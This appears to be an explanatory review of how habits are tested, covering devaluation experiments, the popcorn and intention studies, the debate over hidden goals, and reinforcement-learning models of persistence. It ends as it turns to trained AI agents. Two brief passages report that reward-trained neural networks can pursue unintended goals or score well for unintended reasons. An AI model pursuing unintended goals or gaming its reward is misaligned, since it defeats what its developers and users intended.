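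Time pressure does not always bring out a habit, though. In de Wit's coin experiment, each picture appeared for only a second during the test, and people made no more mistakes after 160 trials of practice than after 32. In another test after the last snack experiment, the pictures appeared for 0.8 seconds. People responded on average to about 22 of the 27 pictures for the food they wanted and to fewer than 3 of the 27 for the other food, however long they had practised.

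In both of de Wit's tests, people only had to hold back a response, whereas Hardwick's volunteers had to replace one response with another. *The evaluation of devaluation* cites a finding by Du and Haith (2025) that *which* response people prepare becomes habitual more easily than *whether* they start it. A test that measures only whether people hold back a response may therefore miss a habit that would appear if they had to make a different one.

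A habit can also slow people down without leading them to do the wrong thing. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) describes a task, devised by Luque and colleagues, in which people give cookies to one of two aliens in exchange for diamonds. The experimenters then make some of the diamonds worthless, so people have to switch aliens. The measure of habit is the *switch cost*, the extra time people take to make the new choice correctly. A tester who recorded only which alien people chose would find that everyone had adapted. Luque and colleagues found that this delay grew with practice, but only under time pressure. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) uses a similar measure to study habits in the brain after three days of practice.

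### Telling people about the change

Dickinson's rats had to taste the pellets to find out that they had become less appealing, but experimenters can simply tell people that an outcome has lost value. They can tell every participant in the same words that gold now costs money, without changing the value of diamonds, whereas eating a lot of one snack can make the other less appealing too. Telling people also partly meets the requirement that the agent know of the change.

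But an announcement can also act as a reminder and suppress the habit being tested. De Wit and colleagues suspected that their "stock market crash" had encouraged people to think about outcomes, which may have overridden any effect of practice. Their snack experiments had a similar weakness, because participants were told every day that they need not press for food they did not want. Tricomi's three-day group, which was told this only once, may have thought about it less.

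Habits can show even after an announcement. Hardwick and Luque both told people explicitly what had changed and still found effects of practice when people had to respond quickly. An announcement probably hides a habit best when people also have plenty of time to act on it.

People may also not fully believe what the experimenter tells them. After the shock experiment, de Wit and colleagues asked people how confident they had been that the signal for the disconnected wrist no longer meant a shock. The average answer was about 85 out of 100. Somebody with a slight doubt had good reason to keep pressing the pedal, because pressing took almost no effort and a shock was unpleasant.

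Experimenters can check this by testing whether people use the information when the usual cue is absent. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, people earned gold and silver coins, which went into separate virtual piggy banks. The experimenters then told them that one bank was full and let them collect coins without the training pictures on the screen. A person who still collected coins for the full bank had presumably misunderstood or did not care. If she avoided those coins without the pictures but went back to earning them when the pictures returned, the pictures would be the likely reason for the change.

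The content of the announcement also matters. When a full piggy bank makes further coins worthless, people have no reason to avoid them, so a bored person might carry on earning them. If collecting gold loses people money, they have a reason to stop. Someone who understands this and keeps pressing for gold is more likely to be acting from habit. But stopping doesn't rule out a habit, because the person may be holding it back to avoid losing money.

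## Everyday habits and the dispute over hidden goals

Habits that people acquire in a laboratory are at most a few weeks old, and most attempts to create them there have failed. Researchers can instead test everyday habits that go back years, but they did not see those habits form and may not know what else a person wants from the action.

### Stale popcorn

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The pull of the past*, gave 98 people at a campus cinema free popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. They watched 15 minutes of film trailers, handed back their boxes for weighing, rated the popcorn, and said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema. Another 60 people did the same in a campus meeting room, but watched music videos instead of trailers.

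In a second experiment, all 89 participants sat in the cinema. Each box had a handle on one side, and the researchers told participants which hand to hold it with, so some had to eat with the hand they did not normally use.

People with strong popcorn habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. Staleness therefore removed one obvious reason to eat it, the taste, but left the cues in place. The table shows how much staleness changed the share of the box people ate, in percentage points. "Weak" and "strong" habits are one standard deviation below and above the average, and an asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

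| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 less | 20 less | 10 less* |
| Meeting room | 11 less* | 17 less | 23 less |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 less* | 1 less* | 9 more* |
| Cinema, other hand | No difference* | 6 less | 13 less* |

Neal and colleagues conclude that people with strong habits ate as much stale popcorn as fresh in the cinema, but not when they ate in a different setting or with the other hand. The first experiment, which compared a cinema with a meeting room, supports this less well than the second. In the cinema, people with strong habits ate an estimated 10 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, with a margin of error from about 23 points less to 4 points more. Their results in the two settings differed by only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. Much of the overall pattern came from people with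 weak habits, who seemed to care less about freshness in the meeting room than in the cinema. The two settings also drew different people, because the researchers recruited filmgoers for the cinema and used flyers for the meeting room.

The second experiment kept everyone in the cinema and randomly assigned which hand people ate with in each session. People with strong habits ate 9 points more of the stale popcorn with their usual hand and 13 points less with the other. Neither figure is reliable by itself, but the gap between them is about 2.5 times its standard error. Changing hands is also a neat test because it disrupts the movement without changing the film or the taste.

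### Intentions, places and pictures

The more strongly people intend to do something, the more they usually do it. Ji and Wood (2007), in *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, looked for cases where this stops being true. They asked 117 students, and later another 116, how strongly they intended to buy fast food and watch television news in the coming week. They also asked the second group about taking the bus. They measured habit strength by multiplying how often a student usually did each activity by how constant circumstances such as the place were. The students then reported what they had done every evening for a week.

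Among students with weak fast-food habits, each extra point of intention on a seven-point scale was associated with about 31 per cent more purchases. Among those with strong habits, it was associated with about 5 per cent fewer, a decrease that could be due to chance. For the bus, each point was associated with 63 per cent more journeys among students with weak habits and 7 per cent more among those with strong habits, though the second figure could also be due to chance. Intentions to watch the news still predicted viewing among students with strong habits, but each point was associated with only 13 per cent more viewing, compared with 34 per cent among those with weak habits.

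The questions may have been too narrow, since a regular passenger may think about getting to campus and hardly at all about the bus. Ji and Wood also asked the later group about broader intentions, such as grabbing something quick and convenient when on the go, and let students describe taking the bus in their own words. These intentions did not predict what students with strong habits did either. For television news, where the broader intention was to keep up with current events, the difference between weak and strong habits disappeared. Ji and Wood suspect they picked the wrong description.

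None of these studies removed the reason for buying fast food. The third of students with the strongest fast-food habits had an average intention of 6.45 out of 7, so most of them meant to buy fast food and did. The results show that the strength of their intention was a poor guide to how often they bought it, but provide much less evidence about whether they would have carried on after deciding to stop.

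*How do habits guide behavior?*, by Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), reports a study of the associations behind running. Students named the place where they usually ran and their two main aims in running, such as losing weight or relaxing. Later, 53 of them were tested on a screen that flashed one of these words for 33 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, and then showed a string of letters. They had to decide whether the letters made a word. Students with stronger running habits recognised "running" and "jogging" faster after the name of their usual place, but not after their aims. Students with moderate habits did seem to associate their aims quickly with running. But students with stronger habits were more inclined to say that their aims made them run, with a correlation of 0.54.

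That last finding is a reason not to settle a person's motive by asking them. The rest is weaker evidence, because the difference between places and aims only just reached statistical significance, and recognising a word is very different from going for a run.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a persistence test. In a small room, 102 students searched photographs for a hidden boot and said "boot" into a microphone when they found it. Some students saw photographs of sports stadiums and others saw kitchens. Students who often went to the campus stadiums spoke louder when looking at stadiums, although there was no crowd to shout over. Looking at kitchens had no such effect. The researchers had told half the students that they would visit a stadium afterwards. This made those students keener to come across as loud, but the effect of the photographs was much the same in both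 groups. The researchers measured how often students went to stadiums but not how loudly they talked there, so they only assumed that frequent visitors had a habit of talking loudly.

If habits depend on cues, moving somewhere new should break them. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of students who transferred to another university. Those who could exercise in a similar place to before, such as an indoor track, kept up their habit whatever their intentions. Only students with strong intentions to exercise carried on when the place had changed.

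The same review describes an experiment with a much more artificial cue. Hungry participants practised choosing carrots whenever a fractal image appeared, and later had to choose between carrots and M&Ms. Those with long practice were more likely to choose carrots when the image was on the screen. The image gave them no obvious reason to want carrots more, although some may have taken it as a hint about what the experimenter expected.

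Wendy Wood co-authored the popcorn, diary, running and transfer student studies, and she is a leading defender of one side of the dispute that follows.

### Slips

A professor, perhaps thinking about his research, walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. When he notices, he turns towards another door. Like Sperber's man at the fridge, he knows the fact that should stop him but does not have it in mind. Wood and colleagues take this example from psychologists who disagree with them about what it shows.

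Slips like the one in the professor example are common. Wood and colleagues cite research in which people recorded six or seven a week. In another study, British smokers reported starting to light up in pubs after smoking there was banned. In a third, a quarter of consumers said they had failed to use a new product as they intended because they fell back on what they used to do. These are self-reports, so they include only slips that people noticed and were willing to call slips. Smokers caught breaking the ban also have some incentive to say they forgot.

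The story of the Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched off in perfect formation is more dramatic, because the habit defeated the purpose of the operation. It is also poorly documented in the literature on habit. Kalis and Ometto call it an often-used example but give no date, unit or witness. They cite a 2016 paper on habit and Graham Allison's 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, published nine years after the events.

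Even if the soldiers did march, the word "unthinkingly" in Kalis and Ometto's version is an interpretation. The men may have been obeying an officer's order to form up. Allison was interested in the standard routines of large organisations, and an army can follow a routine without any soldier acting from habit. The story is best treated as an illustration, like the one about the professor.

### The case for a goal behind every habit

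Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that psychologists don't need to assume that any behaviour is purposeless. They argue that habitual behaviour responds when its goal becomes less valuable or harder to reach. It may respond more slowly than other behaviour, which they attribute to routine making people pay less attention to the consequences of their actions. When a habit lasts long after it has stopped serving its original goal, they think it has probably become attached to another one.

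The laboratory evidence somewhat supports the first part of this, since people in the snack experiments did, on average, press less for the devalued food. It also suggests that someone who runs the persistence test for only a few minutes could mistake slow adjustment for no adjustment. The popcorn researchers weighed each box only before and after the trailers, so nobody knows whether the habitual eaters were slowing down by the last trailer. Watching for longer might not distinguish habit from motive, though, because an unrewarded habit should also fade.

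Slips look harder to explain this way. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, gives the example of someone who sets out for the shops and finds she has driven to work. Kruglanski and Szumowska see such cases as a conflict between two goals. Being in the car activates the usual goal, which overrides the intended one unless the driver exerts enough control. By the same reasoning, the professor at the closed door still had the goal of using the old entrance.

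Neuroskeptic finds this ingenious but asks whether it predicts anything different from the ordinary account. On both views, a familiar situation triggers something, and the driver ends up where she did not mean to go. It is also odd to credit the professor with the goal of using a door he knows is closed. It would make more sense to credit him with an outdated expectation that this door will get him to his office. He would then have a sensible goal and a temporary lapse about how to reach it, which is how Kalis and Ometto see the runner who reaches for her shoes.

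Part of the disagreement is about words. De Houwer points out that ordinary people call a behaviour a habit because someone does it often or keeps doing it. Many psychologists also build a cause into the definition, calling behaviour habitual only if it is brought about by a stimulus and not by its expected consequences. An experimenter can check the influence of a stimulus by presenting it and taking it away. It is much harder to show that no goal plays any part, because devaluing an outcome can fail to change behaviour for other reasons.

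With such a definition, a researcher has to settle what causes a behaviour before she can call it a habit. According to a passage that *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* quotes, Kruglanski and Szumowska complain that definitions of this kind "effectively define away" the question of whether habits are goal-driven. The complaint is fair, but it does not support their own thesis. Under Douskos's conditions, which include only repetition and the tendency it leaves behind, a habit might or might not depend on a goal, and an experimenter would still have to find out which.

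### The charge that the view is untestable

Wood and colleagues reply that, in practice, nothing could refute the claim that every habit serves a goal, because a critic can always suggest another goal. They add that a habit can be in line with a goal without depending on it. Someone who fastens a seatbelt from habit is safer for it, but need not have safety as a goal each time, even unconsciously.

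They also offer evidence against unconscious goals. As they describe goal theory, a goal makes a range of actions available, so a hungry person who wants comfort might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie. A habit brings one particular response to mind. They cite a study of Facebook in which occasional users posted more after others reacted well to their posts, while frequent users did not. When Facebook changed its layout in 2008, frequent users posted less and occasional users posted more. If frequent users were seeking approval, it is odd that getting more of it didn't lead them to post more. They may have had other reasons for posting, such as keeping a record of their lives, but it is not obvious why a new layout would weaken those reasons.

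In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) reply that Wood and colleagues use the word "habit" ambiguously and dismiss goal-based explanations too easily. They see the real question as how far habitual behaviour comes from stimulus-response associations and how far it comes from representations of goals.

The two sides also disagree about one set of data. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues argued that devaluation is a valid test only if it is sensitive enough and aimed at an outcome that might control the behaviour. Wood and colleagues reanalysed the key-press times from De Houwer's fruit experiments. After the points changed, people were slower on the items meant to encourage habits. The difference was about 200 milliseconds at first and had almost disappeared after 36 trials. Wood and colleagues think people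 had to hold back the old response before giving the new one.

De Houwer and colleagues call this reanalysis misleading and say that a finer one supports a goal-based explanation. One reason for caution about the reanalysis is that each fruit in these items is the signal for one response and the result of the opposite one, which makes the items confusing whether or not anyone has a habit. The reanalysis compared different kinds of item after the change. It would be more convincing if it had compared each person's speed on the same items before and after. Wood and colleagues themselves say that the experiments may not be the best test, because people had practised every kind of item a great deal.

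The claim that there is always *some* goal is untestable, as critics say, but a claim about a specific goal can be tested. In the fruit task, De Houwer and colleagues named the points as the goal and changed them. Habit theorists can protect their own view from disproof in a similar way, by calling it habit if people carry on and saying that they suppressed the habit if they stop. Response times are a useful measure because they could reveal a suppressed habit independently, but habit theorists must predict in advance how much people will slow down and on which items.

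*Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* suggests that some researchers still believe in goals behind habits because people tend to see their own habits as driven by goals. Wood and colleagues describe evidence of this tendency from a week-long study of coffee drinkers. Habit and tiredness had about equally large effects on when people drank coffee, but the drinkers thought tiredness mattered far more. This tendency may explain why the view is attractive, but it has no bearing on whether the view is true, and De Houwer's fruit experiments did not rely on people's opinions of their own motives.

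### Naming the goal in advance

Someone who suspects a hidden goal should say what it is before the experiment and work out what else it would lead people to do. In the case of the driver who sets out for the shops and ends up at work, both sides agree that the familiar car and the time of day trigger something. If they trigger the goal of getting to work, she should be able to pursue it by unfamiliar means. For example, if the police have closed her usual road, she might follow the diversion and still arrive at the office, surprised to be there. If they trigger only a habit of making certain turns, that habit doesn't cover the diversion, and she is more likely to remember the shops when she reaches the barrier. One driver would prove little, since a barrier might make anybody stop and think. But a large collection of slips in which people found new ways to the wrong place would be good evidence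 for goals.

De Houwer suggests that people in the popcorn study may have been pursuing a goal. Those who always eat popcorn at the cinema may feel that a film is incomplete without it, and put up with the bad taste for the sake of the experience. He says that if further studies do not support this explanation, researchers should accept that the eating was habitual.

Wood and colleagues object that people who valued the stale popcorn would presumably have said they liked it more than others did. This is unconvincing because participants rated the popcorn, not the experience of eating it during a film. Someone can think the champagne at a wedding is dreadful and still want a glass for the toast. The second experiment in the original study also gives weak support to De Houwer's view. Neal and colleagues asked people to choose between descriptions of what they were doing, and those with stronger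 habits tended to prefer abstract ones, such as "part of the movie experience", to concrete ones, such as chewing. The support is weak because the score also included descriptions unrelated to films, such as "a healthful snack".

The meeting room result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the room lacked both the cinema's cues and any cinematic experience that popcorn might complete. The change of hands is more informative, because popcorn is just as much a part of the evening when eaten with the left hand. If habitual eaters wanted popcorn to complete the experience, they should have kept eating it when it was stale, perhaps more slowly. Instead, freshness seems to have started to matter to them, which fits habit better.

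Kruglanski and Szumowska could instead argue that eating with their non-dominant hand makes people notice what they are eating. On this account, people wanted tasty popcorn all along but weren't paying attention to the taste. Neal and colleagues tried to check this by asking difficult questions about the trailers, assuming that anyone concentrating on the popcorn would remember less. Which hand people used made no clear difference to their answers. But it takes very little attention to notice that popcorn is stale, so the check could easily have missed a change in attention.

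A better experiment would keep the cinema but replace the film with a lecture on fire safety. Participants would sit in the usual seats with the usual boxes of popcorn. Beforehand, the researchers would ask them how much worse a film would be without popcorn. On De Houwer's suggestion, those who answered "a great deal" should have little reason to eat stale popcorn during the lecture. If the seats, the dark and the box are the cues, people with strong habits should eat it anyway. But the film itself may be one of the cues, and Neal and colleagues admit that they do not know which features of the cinema set off the eating. The researchers would therefore first need to serve *fresh* popcorn at a lecture, to check that habitual eaters still tend to eat more of it there than other people do.

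Suppose, using invented numbers, that the strong-habit group has a 0.8 chance of eating as much stale popcorn as fresh at the lecture if they eat out of habit, and a 0.2 chance if they eat because they want a complete cinematic experience. If the researchers thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, seeing the group eat as much stale popcorn as fresh would raise the probability of habit from 0.5 to 0.8, and seeing it eat much less would lower the probability to 0.2. Someone who claims only that the eaters must have had some goal or other hasn't said how likely either result is, so neither result can count for or against the claim.

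## Computational models of why an action persists

A researcher who programs a simulated agent decides what makes it act, whereas nobody can directly check whether a cinema-goer needs popcorn to complete his evening. Running the persistence test on simulated agents shows which processes make an action continue and which changes would distinguish those processes.

Most of these models come from *reinforcement learning*, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent as always being in some *state*, such as standing in front of a lever. The agent takes an action, moves to a new state and may receive a numerical reward. The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Engineers train AI systems in the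 same way, including some neural networks that have ended up pursuing goals nobody intended.

### Storing values or working them out

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, distinguish two ways of arriving at an action's value. A *model-free* agent stores one number for each action in each state and corrects it after each experience. In a common version, the rule is:

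new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the stored value of action *a* in state *s*, r is the reward that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next state, s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what the agent got and what the stored value predicted. The learning rate η sets how much of that gap the agent corrects each time.

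A *model-based* agent stores facts about its surroundings instead. It keeps an estimate of T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* leads from *s* to s′, and of R(s′), the reward on arriving there. When it has to choose, it calculates:

Q(s, a) = the sum over all s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The agent computes the values on the right by repeating the same calculation one step further ahead, so it searches a tree of possible futures, as a chess player does. Its model includes the food, whereas a model-free agent has only a number, which would be the same if the reward had been water.

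Suppose food is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 2. Pressing a lever always brings food and ends the trial, so there are no later rewards. The learning rate is 0.1 and the stored value of pressing starts at 0. The first three presses raise it to 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so pressing looks better than doing nothing only after the third. Until then, the agent presses only because it sometimes tries things at random. After 50 rewarded presses, the stored value is 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or 9.95.

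The food now becomes worthless, and both agents learn this away from the lever. The model-based agent changes the food's value from 10 to 0 in its model, calculates that pressing is worth less than doing nothing, and stops at once. The model-free agent still has a stored value of 9.95 for pressing. In an extinction test, each press produces no food and lowers the stored value by a tenth, so it takes 16 presses for the value to fall below 2.

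A second model-free agent, whose food has not been devalued, would also stop pressing after 16 presses, because it gets no food in the test either. An experimenter comparing the two would find no effect of devaluation. *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* (Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about habits in real animals. Withholding the food matters, because if the lever still delivered food that was now disgusting and worth −10, the first agent's stored value would fall below 2 after only 5 presses.

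### Why briefly trained rats stop

With only 5 training presses, the stored value reaches 4.10 and still needs 7 unrewarded presses to fall below 2. Less practice shortens the persistence, but the agent would again persist just as long if the food had kept its value. A purely model-free agent therefore never shows an effect of devaluation in this test, however little it has practised. Rats with moderate training do press less for food they have come to dislike, so stored values alone cannot explain their pressing.

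Daw and colleagues propose that animals have both systems and follow whichever is more certain, a process known as *arbitration*. In their simulations, each system keeps a distribution of possible values for every action, and the system whose distribution has the smaller variance supplies the value that guides the choice.

The model-based system is more certain early in training because it learns more from each experience. A rat that finds food in the tray can immediately conclude that whatever fills the tray is worth doing. The model-free system first has to store a value for visiting the tray, and can pass some of that value back to the lever press only on a later trial. Practice makes both systems more certain. But the model-based system has to search a tree of possible futures, which is laborious, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the search adds some error that practice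 does not remove. Looking up a stored value adds almost none. After enough practice, the model-free system becomes more certain about the lever, and the simulated rat keeps pressing even after the food is devalued.

The same assumptions predict two exceptions. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so the search adds less error and the model-based system keeps control of behavior. It also keeps control when a rat learns two actions for two different foods, because the rat then has less experience of each action, and old experience becomes less relevant because the world may have changed. This matches the finding that habits do not emerge in such experiments. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about the tray is more limited.

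Their theory also predicts that unexpected changes should bring back the model-based system, as seems to have happened to Bouton's rats when their usual pellets changed. The simulations do not explain why interval schedules make rats insensitive sooner than ratio schedules, because pressing the lever and visiting the tray always produces food in the simulated task.

Dickinson's moderately trained rats had to taste the pellets while not hungry before they would press less. Daw and colleagues suggest that the taste made the model-based system's estimates more certain, rather than teaching the rats what the pellets were now worth. The model-based system then took control of the pressing from the model-free system. Their account also predicts that rats with a damaged model-free system would press less when not hungry, even without tasting the pellets first.

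### When the food moves

Some agents fall between these two. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores the states that an agent can expect to reach, separately from what those states are worth. The value of a state is then:

V(s) = the sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent expects to be in s′ after starting from *s*, with later visits counting for less. *Reward Bases* derives the formula by regrouping terms. If **r** lists the rewards of all the states and **T** holds the probabilities of moving between them when the agent behaves as usual, the values are **r** + γ**Tr** + γ²**T**²**r** + …, which equals (**I** + γ**T** + γ²**T**² + …)**r**, where the sum in parentheses is M. An agent that has stored M can recalculate every value as soon as a reward changes, without searching through possible futures.

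Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door opens onto a corridor that ends at food worth 10, and the right door opens onto a corridor that ends at water worth 2. With no discounting, the agent learns to expect one visit to the food after the left door and one visit to the water after the right. It therefore values the left door at 10 and the right door at 2, and goes left.

If the agent eats the food somewhere else and finds it worthless, the left door's value becomes 1 × 0, and the agent immediately goes right. If the food instead keeps its value but the experimenter swaps it with the water, the agent can discover the swap by starting several times in the corridors, without passing through the doors. It learns that the left corridor now leads to water, but its stored expectation for the left *door* is still one visit to the food. It therefore goes left, and needs several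 more trips from the hall to correct that expectation. A model-based agent with the same experience would combine the two steps, calculate that the left door is worth 2, and go right.

A tester who devalued the food would conclude that this agent goes left to get the food, while a tester who moved the food would conclude that it goes left from habit. Both would be partly right, because the agent's choice depends on the food's current value and on an outdated record of where the door leads.

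The result also depends on how the agent divides the world into states. In this example, food and water were states. If the states were instead the two rooms at the ends of the corridors, swapping their contents would change each room's value but not where each door led, and the agent would adapt at once. So the tester may not know which kind of change she has made until she knows what the agent stores.

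An agent can learn M by correcting prediction errors, much as a model-free agent learns values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* therefore suggests that some choices that look model-based may come from this simpler kind of learning, a possibility that ordinary devaluation experiments cannot rule out.

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested whether people choose this way. In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures and learned which sequence ended in the larger reward. They then saw only the middle and final pictures. In some games the two rewards had been swapped, while in others the rewards stayed the same but each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture. Either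 change made the other starting picture the better one. People then rated which starting picture they preferred.

A model-free agent would not change its preference after a change to either the rewards or the links, because it never saw the starting pictures again. A model-based agent would change its preference equally in both cases, and an agent with only a successor representation would change it only when the rewards had moved. People changed their preferences most after the rewards changed, less after the links changed, and least when neither changed. They also took longer to answer after the links had changed. A mixture of the successor representation and model-based choice fitted these results best.

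Perhaps people learn about rewards faster than they learn about links. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a model-based learner of this sort, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links. In the second experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, which bears on this possibility, 88 people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. In one condition no link changed, but a large new reward changed the best choice in one of the middle rooms. A person who was only slow to learn about links should have adapted easily, but a successor representation would fail because its expectations for the first room reflect the choices the person used to make in the middle one.

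People changed their first choice about as often in this condition as when the links had changed, and less often than after a simple change of reward. This is good evidence against the slow-learning explanation. But each person made only one test choice in each condition, so the experiment shows more about people on average than about how any individual chooses.

### Repetition without values

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects to equating habit with model-free learning, because model-free learning depends entirely on past rewards, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of outcomes.

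*Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2012) reports an experiment that makes the objection more concrete. Some rats earned 120 deliveries of sucrose by pressing a lever, and others earned 360. The sucrose then arrived every 10 seconds without a press, but each press delayed it by another 10 seconds. Control rats received sucrose at the same times whether or not they pressed. The rats with less training learned to press less than their controls, but those with more training did not.

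A model-free agent should learn to wait instead of pressing when only waiting brings food, because it gets feedback throughout. Suppose pressing has a stored value of 9.95 and waiting has a stored value of 2, but pressing now brings nothing and waiting brings food worth 10. If the agent tries both equally often with a learning rate of 0.1, waiting has the higher value after 6 tries of each. Pauli and colleagues describe one way to make pressing persist longer in such a model, which is to let the learning rate fall during long, stable training. At a rate of 0.01, the agent would need 59 tries of each.

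Dezfouli and Balleine reject this repair because a low learning rate cannot explain devaluation experiments, in which the animal gets no feedback about the food's new value. The objection seems weak because stored values already explain those experiments, and the low rate only has to explain this one.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, offer a simpler account, in which an agent becomes more likely to do something merely because it has recently done it. A rule of this kind is:

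new H(a) = old H(a) + β × [d(a) − old H(a)]

H(a) is the strength of the habit, β sets how fast it changes, and d(a) is 1 if the agent has just done *a* and 0 if it has done something else. The rule contains no reward term. With β at 0.1, 50 presses in a row bring the strength to 0.995, and a press for worthless food raises it slightly further. The habit weakens only when the agent does something else, so a separate goal-directed system has to make the agent stop. In simulations, the model of Miller and colleagues reproduced insensitivity to devaluation and to broken links between action and reward, the effects of reward schedules, and people's tendency to repeat earlier choices in tasks with many choices.

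The two accounts differ on what would break a habit. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) points out that if habits depended on values, learning a new value should be enough to change them. On Miller's account, the person also has to do something different and keep doing it.

An experimenter could separate repetition from reward by making the more common action the less rewarding one. Suppose a person has to press a left key 80 times for 5 points a press and a right key 20 times for 10 points a press, in mixed order. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored values would be about 5.0 for the left key and 8.8 for the right, while the habit strengths would be around 0.8 and 0.2. If the person later preferred the left key, stored values would be an unlikely explanation.

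Two studies that fitted models to people's choices support an effect of repetition. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports a bias towards repeated actions that does not depend directly on past rewards and reduces goal-directed control. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, habit strength grew with the number of repetitions, and the researchers conclude that people learned their habits through repetition only. But people may also store values for actions. Pauli and colleagues describe an agent that adds the influences of repetition and stored values, and a small contribution from values would be hard to detect in someone who mostly repeats actions that have been rewarded.

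### Fixed sequences of actions

Dezfouli and Balleine think model-free learning is unnecessary for a different reason. Their agent is always model-based when it chooses, but it can choose a whole sequence of actions as one unit. Once a sequence begins, each action triggers the next, and the agent does not consider what state it has reached.

Running a sequence saves time but risks a mistake. The agent joins two actions together if

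expected loss from not checking < average reward per second × seconds saved

In one simulation, a considered choice takes 0.4 seconds and the next step in a sequence takes 0.1, so following the sequence saves 0.3 seconds. If the agent earns 2 units of reward a second, the time saved is worth 0.6 units. Suppose that pressing a lever turns on either a light or a tone, with equal probability, and that going to the tray is always best after the light. If going to the tray after the tone earns 1 unit less than the best alternative, the expected loss is 0.5 units, which is less than 0.6, so the sequence forms. If it earns 2 units less, the expected loss is 1 unit and the agent keeps checking whether the light or the tone came on.

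In a simulation of the lever experiment, the agent learned to go to the tray and then back to the lever as a single sequence. The food arrived in the middle of this sequence, and the agent returned to the lever because that was the next step, not because of what it expected pressing to bring. After 3,000 choices the sequence had not yet formed, and devaluation reduced pressing at once. After 9,000 choices the agent kept pressing until its average reward had fallen so far that saving time was no longer worth much. The sequence then broke up and the agent adapted. The same thing happened when pressing delayed the food, so this model explains both results without a special learning rate.

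Some animals seem to act this way. In a study that Dezfouli and Balleine describe, monkeys learned to push three lit buttons in a fixed order. When the third light moved, they kept pushing the old third button for a trial or two. Rats learned to turn right for food in a T-shaped maze, which experimenters then rotated so that the rats started from the opposite side. After moderate practice, the rats went to where the food had been, but after long practice they turned right again. Brett's watchman fits this pattern less well, since he interrupted his routine to say hello.

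An agent of this kind still responds to the value of a sequence's outcome. Ostlund and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. When one of the foods lost its value, the rats performed the sequence leading to it less often. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) describes goal-directed choice as using ready-made sequences, which makes it somewhat less flexible. A person could therefore start a sequence for a reason and perform a step in the middle of it that no longer had a reason.

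### What each change can tell apart

The table compares the five kinds of agent after long practice, leaving out any second system that might take over. In the first two tests, the agent learns of the change somewhere other than where it chooses, and gets no further feedback about the change during the test.

| How the agent chooses | Food loses its value | Food moves | Acting delays the food |
|---|---|---|---|
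| Model-based | Stops at once | Stops at once | Stops once it learns of the delay |
| Successor representation | Stops at once | Continues | Stops with experience |
| Stored values | Continues | Continues | Stops with experience |
| Repetition alone | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Fixed sequences | Continues if the change affects only the middle of a sequence | Continues if the change affects only the middle of a sequence | Continues until the sequence breaks up |

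If an action stops when its outcome loses value, the tester can rule out control by stored values or repetition alone. But she cannot tell whether the agent worked out the consequences afresh or relied on an old expectation of where the action leads. She can distinguish these two possibilities by moving the outcome, provided the agent has not practised the new route from its starting point.

If the action continues after devaluation, the cause could be stored values, repetition or a fixed sequence. Making the action delay its own reward helps distinguish stored values from repetition, because an agent with stored values should stop fairly soon. However, if that agent's learning rate has fallen, it could look like one that merely repeats itself. The two-key experiment avoids this problem because stored values and repetition favour different actions in it.

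The tester can separate repetition from a fixed sequence by interrupting the sequence, for example by putting the rat in front of the lever before it has visited the tray. If the tray visit triggers the pressing, the rat now has to evaluate the press by itself and should not press when the food is worthless. If the sight of the lever triggers a habit formed by repetition, the rat should still press. A defender of the repetition account could reply that the tray visit was part of the cue, so the tester would need to have the defender specify the cue before the experiment.

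## Behavioural tests on trained AI agents

A programmer who writes a simulated rat can look up the rule that keeps it pressing the lever, but engineers who train a neural network have no such rule to consult. They reward good results, and a training algorithm adjusts a huge number of connections in the network. The network may then score well for reasons nobody intended. One way to look for those reasons is to change whatever earned the reward and watch what the network does.

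### Three explanations instead of two

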